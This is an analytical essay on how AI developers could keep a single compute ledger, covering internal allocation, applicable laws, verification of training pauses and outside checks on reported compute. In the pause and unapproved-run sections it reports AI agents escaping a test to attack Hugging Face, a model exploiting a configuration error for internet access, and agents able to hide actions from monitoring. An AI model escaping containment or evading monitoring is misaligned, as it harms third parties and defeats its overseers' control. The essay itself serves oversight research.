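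A company can instead give each team a budget and charge it for the chip-hours it uses. The infrastructure department has to track each team's usage to bill it, so the company gets usage records as a by-product. Kahn describes such budgets at OpenAI, where teams received a quarterly allocation and could request extra chips, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings. He doesn't mention internal charges.

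Google Brain, a research lab that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, had an internal market in which researchers spent credits on chips at a price that moved with demand, according to Dai and another former researcher, Anna Goldie. Goldie also said that researchers pooled credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. This was a sensible way to use idle budgets, but it made the credit accounts an unreliable record of who did what. A run identifier avoids this problem because it stays with the job regardless of whose credits are used.

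### What corporate finance suggests

Economists have studied the same choice about money. They call the competition for funds inside a company an internal capital market. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), Jeremy Stein argued that a headquarters, unlike a bank, can take money from one project and give it to a better one. He called this winner-picking. It can make a company more valuable even if the headquarters cannot raise more money in total, and it may work best when the projects are few and closely related.

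*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), by David Scharfstein and Stein, describes a drawback. In their model, division managers put effort into strengthening their bargaining position instead of running their divisions. The chief executive then has to offer them more to stay. A bigger capital budget costs the chief executive less than cash, because investors bear the loss, so weak divisions end up with too much capital. Goldie's departure from Google resembles part of this model. She said the company offered her more computing power to keep her from leaving to found a start-up.

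The evidence on real companies is mixed. Owen Lamont (1997) found that oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses after the oil price collapsed in 1986, so divisions do depend on a common pool of money. But Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz (1998) found no sign that headquarters directed the shared money to the divisions with the best prospects. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller (2015) got a more favourable result. When a new airline route made a factory easier for headquarters to reach, investment rose there and fell by about as much at the company's other factories, and the company as a whole became more productive. This happened only in companies that were short of funds.

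Belén Villalonga (2004) showed how much such findings can depend on the records. Using the companies' own definitions of their divisions, she found that diversified companies traded at a discount to specialised ones. When she regrouped the same companies' activities using more consistent government data, the discount became a premium. A compute ledger has the same weakness if each developer defines its own categories of use.

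None of these studies looked at chips. AI developers are short of computing, much as the companies in Giroud and Mueller's study were short of money, and their projects are closely related, which favours central allocation. They can also reassign chips within hours, whereas a factory stays where it is. But a headquarters can rank established businesses by their profits, and it has much less evidence for judging early research. Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 believing that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and said it wasn't clear at the time that Google would pursue it. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. This is one case chosen with hindsight, so it doesn't show that committees pick badly, only that they have to guess which research will become important.

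Competition for chips can also make the ledger less accurate. Dai said that researchers who want more computing now often choose short-term questions that might contribute to the next version of Gemini, because leaders find these more convincing. If the team that submits a job also picks its purpose from the ledger's list, it will tend to pick the one management favours that year. Somebody outside the team should therefore compare a sample of the labels with the code that ran.

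### Who can stop a run, and who would notice one

A committee can stop a run by reassigning its chips, as Google did with some research projects in 2024. But Google did this to make room for a bigger run, and a committee would probably be much slower to stop a big run that the company's plans depend on. When teams have their own budgets, the head of a team can stop a run, but management can do so only by taking back chips it has already granted. In an internal market, researchers who have paid for their chips expect to keep them, so management would have to suspend its own rules to stop a run.

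Unplanned runs are easiest to catch under a committee, because it has a list of approved runs. Engineers can set the schedulers to refuse any large job without an identifier from that list. Budgets give weaker protection, since a team can stay within its budget and still train a model that nobody else knows about. At 40% utilisation, the 5 million chip-hours of other uses at site A would be enough for a run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a market, a large purchase raises the price, so other researchers would notice that someone was running something big but wouldn't know what it was.

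Central allocation also gives a few executives a lot of discretion. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's vice president of research told the alignment team when its requests for extra chips were refused, and that others, including the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. They also said that after Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders, left, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its chips. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, a special class of share lets Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. If so, whoever allocates Anthropic's chips ultimately answers to a small group.

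An executive who controlled both the chips and the ledger could start a large run and record it as ordinary research. Accountants guard against the equivalent fraud through separation of duties, so that no one person approves a payment, makes it and records it. A developer could do the same with compute. The keeper of the ledger would report to the finance department or the board instead of the head of research, and would have direct read access to the scheduler at every site. A run above a set size would need approval from two departments. The engineers who administer the schedulers would not be able to edit the ledger.

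American technology companies have already accepted a similar structure for safety controls on paper. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the chief executives of Nvidia, Meta and others signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. It encourages each company to monitor models during training, have an internal team check that these controls work, engage an outside auditor and appoint an independent committee to oversee the work. The same people could check the compute ledger at little extra cost. However, the accord only encourages these steps, and separation of duties fails if the people involved collude or if one chief executive can overrule them all.

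### When somebody else owns the chips

A provider can cut off a developer's access to chips, so part of the power to stop a run lies outside the company. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might curtail, reprice or terminate the computing they provide, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. Regulators might welcome a second party that can stop a run, but the provider will use that power for its own reasons, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic.

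Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft resell its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. These ties weaken the provider's bill as independent evidence of how much computing a customer used. An ordinary provider has little reason to help a customer misreport its computing, but one that owns part of the customer loses money if a regulator halts the customer's training run. The provider's records are still useful, because a false bill would also make its own accounts false.

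Anthropic is moving away from a cloud-only model towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. Partners will provide the land, power and day-to-day operation of the sites, according to UA.News. This makes an internal ledger easier to keep, since Anthropic can run its own scheduler on all the chips, but outsiders may lose a source of information. A cloud provider usually knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, while a company that runs only the building may see little more than how much electricity it uses.

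Joint ventures create a different problem, because both companies may list the same chips as their own, or neither may. Suppose two developers share a site with 30,000 chips, with one entitled to 20,000 and the other to 10,000. If the larger partner borrows 5,000 chips for 30 days, it gains 3.6 million chip-hours, or 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If both ledgers list only the chips each partner is entitled to, the larger partner's declared uses would exceed its supply, and some of the smaller partner's chips would seem to have been idle without explanation. The site operator can prevent this by recording which partner used each chip in each hour.

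### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A company can also promise to use its chips for a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than humans to follow human intent. The company promised this work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. All six of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%, and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

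According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. To see how much this matters, suppose a company has secured 50,000 chips when it makes the promise, and its fleet then doubles each year, to 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000. A chip-year is one chip in use for a year.

| Reading of "20%" | Chips for alignment in years 1 to 4 | Total chip-years |
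|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original fleet every year | 10,000 each year | 40,000 |
| 5% of the original fleet every year | 2,500 each year | 10,000 |
| 1% of the original fleet for three years, then 17% | 500, 500, 500, 8,500 | 10,000 |
| 20% of the current fleet every year | 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 | 150,000 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. OpenAI said "secured to date", which rules out the last reading, although many people who heard "20% of its compute" probably understood it that way. Even 10,000 chips a year would be only 2.5% of the fleet by the fourth year. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips the company had ordered but not yet received.

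The share can also depend on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or operations. Suppose 20% of a company's chips are A100s and the rest are H100s, which perform about three times as many operations per hour. If the company gives all the A100s to alignment research, that research gets 20% of the chip-hours but less than 8% of the operations.

It was also unclear which work counted. OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team's chips may have been only part of its effort. But it had also said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. In July 2024 a U.S. Senate letter asked OpenAI either to describe how it would dedicate the 20% or to state the actual percentage. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).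 The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. Under this wording, work on ChatGPT's safety could count towards the 20%.

Kahn's evidence that the team received far less than 20% is fairly strong, even though his sources were anonymous. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken its promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and the company could claim to have met the broader version with work that the original announcement treated as separate. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by promising, for example, at least 21.9 million H100-hours each quarter (10,000 chips running continuously) for a published list of alignment projects. Anyone with access to a ledger that recorded each job's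 purpose could then check the total.

A record of this kind would have other uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how they divide their compute among research activities, partly because a shift towards running models internally could be a sign that AI is doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward for companies, but note that somebody still has to develop systems to classify the uses. Public estimates are too coarse to replace such systems. Epoch AI, for instance, divides OpenAI's 2025 compute into one half for customers and one for all research and development.

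### Money as a second trail

Developers pay for their chips, so their financial records can reveal computing that is missing from the ledger. At site C, the developer reserved 16.8 million chip-hours. If the contract price is $2 per chip-hour, the provider should have invoiced $33.6 million. If the finance department paid $50.4 million, the developer probably rented another 8.4 million chip-hours, enough for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. An auditor can find this discrepancy without looking at job records, and it is hard to hide because the payment also appears as revenue in the provider's books.

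An auditor can check the number of chips a developer owns against depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years the company expects to use it. Suppose the 45,000 chips at site A cost $30,000 each and the developer writes them off evenly over five years. The annual charge should be $270 million. A charge of $360 million could mean 60,000 chips or a write-off period of less than four years, so the auditor needs the list of equipment as well as the total. Depreciation also stops when the write-off period ends, even though the chips may keep working for years.

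Casper and colleagues suggest using cost and compute as failsafes for each other in case of error or fraud. For example, a payment to an unknown provider is strong evidence that a site is missing from the ledger, but a poor guide to how many operations the site performed.

One reason is that developers pay for computing they don't use. About 80% of the $518 billion that Anthropic expected to spend over a decade is non-cancellable or due regardless of usage. Anthropic also has to pay the difference if its spending with Google falls short of the agreed minimum. Converting such payments into chip-hours would overstate how much computing it used, as with the bill for reserved chips at site C.

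Prices are another difficulty, especially when the supplier is also an investor. According to CNA, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity expected to exceed $20 billion. AMD could have discounted the chips in return for cheaper shares, or the reverse, and an outsider can't tell from these two amounts whether it did.

Even the total of Anthropic's commitments is uncertain. The company blacked it out in the public version of its prospectus, filed in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Press estimates range from Reuters' $518 billion, based on the earlier draft, to MarketWatch's $807 billion, which includes potential spending. These estimates measure different things, so the gap between them isn't evidence of misreporting.

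Past spending is more certain, but it still gives only a rough estimate of operations. Downing estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had spent all of it on H100s at $1.50 to $3 per hour, it would have bought between 2 and 4 billion chip-hours. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the chips would have performed between 1.4 × 10²⁷ and 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a sixfold range. The true range is wider because Anthropic uses several types of chip and doesn't disclose the mix. An auditor who could read the contracts would know the prices and the types of chip, but would still need the developer's logs to work out utilisation.

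## What do laws require today, and what would a single ledger add?

A regulator can use a developer's job records and contracts only if a law requires the developer to hand them over. As of December 2026, AI laws mostly concern single models and the incidents they cause. None of the laws described below requires a developer to account for all of its computing. A US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 came closer, because it covered computing clusters as well as models.

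### The EU's AI Act

The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who have to test the models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* gives the developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice has to include the information that demonstrates this. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

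*Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and supply it on request. *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to include the computing used for training, the training time and the energy consumed. A developer that doesn't know the energy figure may estimate it from the computing figure. The two figures will then agree even if the computing figure is wrong, so a regulator can't use one to check the other. Developers of open models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

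All of these duties apply model by model. For R-17, the hypothetical three-site run, the Commission would learn the total of 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but not about the company's 6.5 million chip-hours of other declared uses or the 0.3 million that nobody could explain.

The Commission might be able to ask for more. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. It could argue that it needs the whole ledger to be sure that a model's total doesn't omit a rented site. A developer could reply that computing spent on other models is irrelevant to the one being assessed, and nobody has settled the point. The article also applies only to the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", so the Commission could not use it to get the bill for site C from the company that rents out the chips.

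These powers have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission first used them in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents their models had caused and which took place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). None of these accounts describes the Commission asking how much computing a company used.

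It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a developer keeps to itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for example where the model is essential to a product. An earlier Commission document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describes an exemption for purely internal processes that does not cover models with systemic risk. There is more dispute about models in testing. Legal experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* think the Act generally doesn't apply to them before they reach the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but said they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading,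 a developer could work on an internal model for months before most of the duties took effect, although Article 52 seems to require notice as soon as the developer knows the model will exceed the threshold.

The threshold is under dispute. France and Germany pushed to raise it so that their own companies would face less of a burden (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's online edition of the Act, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still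 sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. It applies once a developer starts training a model it intends to take past that amount. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see from internal use of their models. This last duty covers models that haven't been released to customers, which EU law may not. But SB 53 uses the number of operations only to decide who is covered, and developers don't have to report it.

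New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version, passed in 2025, defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train its frontier models. A developer would have needed something like a central account, in dollars, to know whether the law applied. The amended act follows California and uses revenue instead, which is easier to establish but doesn't measure computing.

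The audits that Illinois' SB 315 provides for could fill part of the gap, depending on what the auditor examines. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework without looking at job logs, but confirming that a model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would require records from every data centre used to train it.

### The American order that counted clusters

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs, including planned ones, of more than 10²⁶ operations (or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences). It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

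Until the Commerce Department could write a better definition, the order defined a large cluster as machines in a single data centre, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster takes 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the two duties matched fairly well for a developer with one big site.

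The reporting rules could miss much of the computing power of a developer with several data centres. Suppose a developer had 90,000 H100s at each of three sites. No site would have reached 10²⁰ operations per second, so the developer would not have had to report any of its 270,000 chips until it planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Linking the sites would not have changed this, because the definition covered only machines in one building or campus. Removing that condition but still requiring fast links would not have helped much either, since Google DeepMind's researchers have simulated training across eight data centres with less than one gigabit per second between them.

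In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it had not adopted the rule when the order ended.

| Law | One model's training compute | A site's capacity | A developer's whole use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reported above 10²⁵ FLOP, otherwise documented | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Decides who is covered, not reported | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Decides who is covered, not reported | No | No |
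| US executive order (2023 to January 2025) | Large runs reported, including planned ones | Reported for large clusters | No |

The empty last column means that three kinds of computing stay hidden: work on models below a threshold, however many there are; research that belongs to no released model; and running models inside the company. At OpenAI in 2024, such research probably cost several times as much as the final training runs.

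### Notice before a run begins

A large training run can far exceed the EU's compute threshold before the two-week notification deadline. If all three sites in the example start together, their 80,000 chips at 40% utilisation perform 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 3.6 days. A developer that waited until then and used the full two weeks would notify the Commission when training had already used 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost five times the threshold.

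The deadline therefore has to run from the day the developer knows that the model will exceed the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing in advance. Erben and colleagues reviewed the points in a model's development at which the developer learns more about its plans, and proposed that notice be due when it commits resources to pre-training. They also said the law needs to be clearer about how certain the developer must be.

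A ledger would establish when the developer knew that a run would cross the threshold. Suppose management approves R-17 on 10 January, with a trillion parameters, 24 trillion tokens and a start on 1 March. The planned total is 6 × 10¹² × 24 × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is clearly over the threshold. Notice is therefore due by 24 January, five weeks before training starts. Without a dated entry for the approval, the developer could say that the plan stayed uncertain until March, and a regulator would have little evidence to the contrary.

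Plans made this way are usually accurate enough. Meta's planned figure for Llama 3.1 405B was about 5% above what the run used. The harder cases come after pre-training. Suppose a developer plans 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 1.5 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, which keeps the total just under 10²⁵. The reinforcement learning goes well, and the team doubles it. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which the developer could foresee only from the day it agreed to the extension. With a ledger that adds up every stage under one model, the developer can see that day that the total will pass 10²⁵. If the pre-training and reinforcement-learning teams kept separate records, neither record would show this.

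Early notice disadvantages the developer by revealing the size and timing of a run, which competitors would like to know. It also means that developers file notices for runs that management later cancels, but this is a minor problem because a correction takes one line.

### Limits on a developer's total

With a ledger, a government could limit the total compute a developer uses for training in a given period, instead of the compute it uses for each model. None of the laws above does this. Such a limit would remove the advantage of splitting work into several models that each stay below a threshold.

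The number of available chips puts a ceiling on training compute that doesn't depend on how anyone labels the jobs. The company in the example had 113.3 million chip-hours over the period. If every chip had run at full speed, the total would have been 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, it would have been 2.4 × 10²⁶. A verified chip count would therefore be enough to show that the developer had almost certainly complied with a limit of 3 × 10²⁶. If the limit were 2 × 10²⁶, the developer would also need job records to show either that utilisation was lower or that some of the chips were serving customers.

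The weak point is distinguishing training from other computing, because generating synthetic data looks much like answering customers' queries. If the limit covers only training, a developer close to it has a reason to report synthetic data generation as work for customers. If it covers all computing, it also restricts how many customers the developer can serve. A developer could also buy synthetic data from another company, whose chips appear in a different ledger.

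### Confirming a pause: OpenAI in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. When it was published, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

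The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

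If OpenAI kept a ledger of the kind described here, its entries would have had to look roughly like this:

| Kind of job | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models | None for two weeks | None for 11 days |
| Smaller training runs | Allowed | Allowed for less capable models |
| Evaluations | Allowed | None for the most capable models |
| Internal use of the most capable models | Restricted | None |
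| Serving customers | Not part of the pause | Not part of the pause |

Total chip-hours would not have to fall when a training run is paused. Pausing a 50,000-chip run for two weeks frees 16.8 million chip-hours, which a company short of computing will use for something else. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it gave more computing to understanding how its systems reason and act. Someone monitoring electricity use at OpenAI's data centres might have noticed no change.

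The work permitted during a training pause also resembles the forbidden work. Producing attempts for reinforcement learning uses the same operations as running an evaluation or answering a customer, and the difference appears only when the training program changes the parameters. The ledger's hashes of loaded and saved models are therefore the best evidence of a pause. Many jobs may load the paused model, but none should save a changed version.

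OpenAI's August pause would need exceptions to this rule, because the smaller training runs also save models, and some of those runs may have started from the paused one. The developer would have to list the smaller runs in advance, with a maximum size for each. The verifier could then add them up to check that they weren't the large run split into pieces.

A developer could still generate attempts during the pause under the label "evaluation", store them, and train on them afterwards. In the earlier example of a model that writes eight answers to each question and trains on two, generation takes 57% of the operations, so more than half of the computing could be done while the parameters stayed fixed. The real gain would be smaller, because attempts are most useful when they come from the current version of the model, and a stored batch goes out of date soon after training resumes. A verifier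 could look for this practice by checking whether the first jobs after the pause read files created during the pause.

The computing used for monitoring offers another check on how much work a developer reports. At OpenAI, software inspects every token that certain models produce and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. If a ledger showed two million chip-hours of monitoring during a pause, that ratio would imply about ten million chip-hours of monitored work. A developer that reported only one million would need to explain the difference. OpenAI says the share varies substantially between workloads, so the check is rough.

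The September pause shows why exact definitions matter. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. This was sensible work, but internal use of the most capable models could have fallen to zero only if the agents ran on older ones. The press accounts do not establish which models the agents ran on, but OpenAI's ledger would.

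Outsiders had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's word. They learned on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The date of the September incident is uncertain. NDTV gives 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun on 20 September. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, saw some of OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and they had not verified the company's repairs. Their findings concerned OpenAI's safeguards, and nobody outside the company has published evidence of what its chips did during either pause.

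There is no particular reason to doubt OpenAI's account of its August pause. It is unusually specific about what continued, and a company that wanted to exaggerate would have left those details out. But if several companies or countries agreed to pause together, they would need better evidence, since each would want to know that the others had stopped too.

### Runs that nobody approved

ECO reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. A ledger could help with part of this problem, because it would reveal large jobs without an approved identifier and busy chips with no recorded job. The unexplained 0.3 million chip-hours at site A, for example, could be a logging error, an engineer's private experiment,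 or work that an AI agent started on its own.

A single ledger would probably not have detected the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were part of an evaluation OpenAI had approved, so their chip-hours would have appeared under a valid identifier with the correct purpose. The ledger records how much computation a job uses and what the job is for, but not what the model writes or which computers it contacts. At most, it could have shown an evaluation using far more tokens than planned, if the number of agents had grown beyond the plan.

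If an agent breaks into somebody else's servers and computes there, the developer's ledger won't record the work, because the developer doesn't own or rent those chips. Network controls and monitoring protect against this much better. The ledger is better suited to large, sustained uses of chips the developer owns or rents, such as a secret training run.

### How much research AI does

A company could also use its ledger to see how much of its research is automated. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for this, because automated research might advance dangerous capabilities faster than safety work, or leave fewer people who understand what the company is building. Metric 12 is how a company divides its computing among activities.

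Suppose a ledger records whether a person or an AI agent started each job. The figures are in millions of chip-hours.

| Use | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | 60 |
| Final training runs | 20 | 30 |
| Research jobs started by people | 35 | 38 |
| Research jobs started by AI agents, and the agents themselves | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 150 |

The last kind of use has grown from 5% of all computing to 15%, and from an eighth of research jobs outside the final runs to more than a third. An outsider who saw only the split between customers and research would conclude that nothing had changed, because it stays at 40% to 60%.

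The ledger would need to define the agents' computing carefully. If it counted only the computing that the agents use to think and write code, the last row might be one million chip-hours instead of 22 million, because most of the computing goes into the experiments they start. An engineer asking an agent to run one experiment is also different from an agent planning fifty by itself, but the scheduler may record both as jobs from the agent's account. Even a large share of computing doesn't prove that the research was good.

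Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and want companies to combine several. For example, agents might use more compute simply because the company bought more chips. But if their compute use grows while the number of researchers falls and the company lets AI make more of its important decisions, there is much more reason for concern.

They suggest that governments develop confidential reporting for this metric, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect commercial secrets better than separate figures, but only if enough companies take part. If only two contribute, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Totals also hide the most important case, one company moving much faster than the rest, so the government would need the separate figures even if the public did not. In the meantime, outside researchers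 can estimate the metric from public sources, and Chan and colleagues consider it one of the feasible places to start.

### If compute matters less

The strongest objection to a single ledger is that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what models can do. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, as developers rely more on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and extra compute when a model answers. Developers also update models so often that it is hard to say when one ends and the next begins. A precise total might therefore give regulators false confidence.

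They argue that training compute is still the best available measure before a model is in use, because the alternatives do worse on the same requirements. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and would no longer tie it to a fixed level of ability. If tens of models exceed the EU's threshold, it no longer identifies such a small group. A ledger would make the threshold easier to adjust, since a regulator that receives comparable totals from every developer can rank the models and set the threshold below the twentieth model's total.

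The Act already treats the compute figure as a reason to look more closely, and other uses of a ledger could work the same way. An unexplained gap, or a sudden rise in computing by agents, would lead a verifier to ask questions, and the answers would determine what happened next. An error in the ledger would then waste some staff time, but if the figure alone decided the outcome, the same error could halt a product.

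This reply works better against false alarms than against missed dangers. A small model that learned from a strong teacher may never reach any threshold, so no rule would flag it for examination. The Commission can designate such a model itself, but only if it knows the model exists. A developer-wide ledger has an advantage over a threshold for single models here, because it would list the small model, its teacher and the compute used to run both. To pick the small model out from hundreds of other entries, the regulator would still need to know something about it besides its compute.

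## How can an outsider check a reported figure?

An outsider can check a developer's figure against evidence ranging from the finished model to signed records from every chip. Evidence that reveals more is generally harder to fake, but developers are less willing to share it.

To see what each method would catch, suppose the developer of R-17 reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, when the run used 1.45 × 10²⁶. The regulator knows the run took place and doubts only the reported amount.

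### The finished model and the developer's own estimates

The least intrusive check needs only access to the model. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its training compute, so a regulator can also work backwards from test scores to the compute such a model would usually need. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models reported as clearly below the threshold. R-17 would perform like a model trained with 16 times as much compute as its developer reported, which ought to make a regulator suspicious. But the developer could answer that it had better data or a strong teacher model. Since that would be true for many models, the check gives a regulator reason to ask questions but little more.

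In the next check, which uses documents, the regulator asks for two estimates of training compute and divides the larger by the smaller. One estimate is based on the model's size and training tokens, and the other on the chips used and the training time. Erben and colleagues would treat a ratio above ten as evidence of non-compliance.

The limit is this high because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and a regulator shouldn't accuse a company of breaking the law over a wrong guess about utilisation. It would catch a developer that reported the size of its dataset as the number of training tokens when the model went through the data 164 times, but not one that confused servers with chips, which is an error of only a factor of eight. A lower limit would be more useful for deciding when to ask questions. Among the 23 models that Erben and colleagues compared, the average gap was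 a factor of 1.4, so a factor of three would already be unusual.

No limit helps if the developer falsifies both estimates by the same factor, as in this example:

| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 24 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Estimate from the model (FLOP) | 1.44 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 100.8 million | 6.3 million |
| Estimate from the chips (FLOP) | 1.45 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ |

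The reported estimates agree to within about 1%, which is closer than most honest developers get. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison can't detect fraud, since the regulator sees only what the developer discloses. The 23 models provide no evidence about fraud either, because their developers published the details voluntarily and had no threshold to avoid.

A third estimate, based on electricity use, would make the fraud harder. If each chip, including its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run used about 141 gigawatt-hours, but the reported chip-hours would account for only 9. The AI Act lets developers estimate energy use from compute, so the regulator would need meter readings from the electricity companies that supply the three sites.

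### What a compute provider can see

Rented sites have records that somebody other than the developer keeps, and bills are only one kind:

| Record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Chips reserved, hours | Yes | Hardly |
| Whole cluster | Power, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, usually by working more slowly |
| Single servers | Chip activity, memory traffic | Some providers do | Partly, usually by working more slowly |
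| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | Normally not | |

Providers told researchers in six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024 that they often already collect cluster and server readings to improve their services. A large pre-training run should be easy to recognise in these readings because it occupies tens of thousands of chips, keeps them steadily busy, produces regular traffic between them and exchanges little data with the internet.

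Recognising smaller or less typical jobs is harder. Researchers trained programs on readings from more than 3,000 AI jobs, and the programs were 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs a job used. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. A 5% error rate would also be too high if every error led to a false report to a regulator.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how providers could turn such records into a regular report. The provider would apply the chip-based formula for each customer. If it hasn't measured utilisation, it would use a standard assumption or estimate the operations from power. It would then add up the customer's jobs, check that they match the chip-hours it billed, and send the total to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor twice a year.

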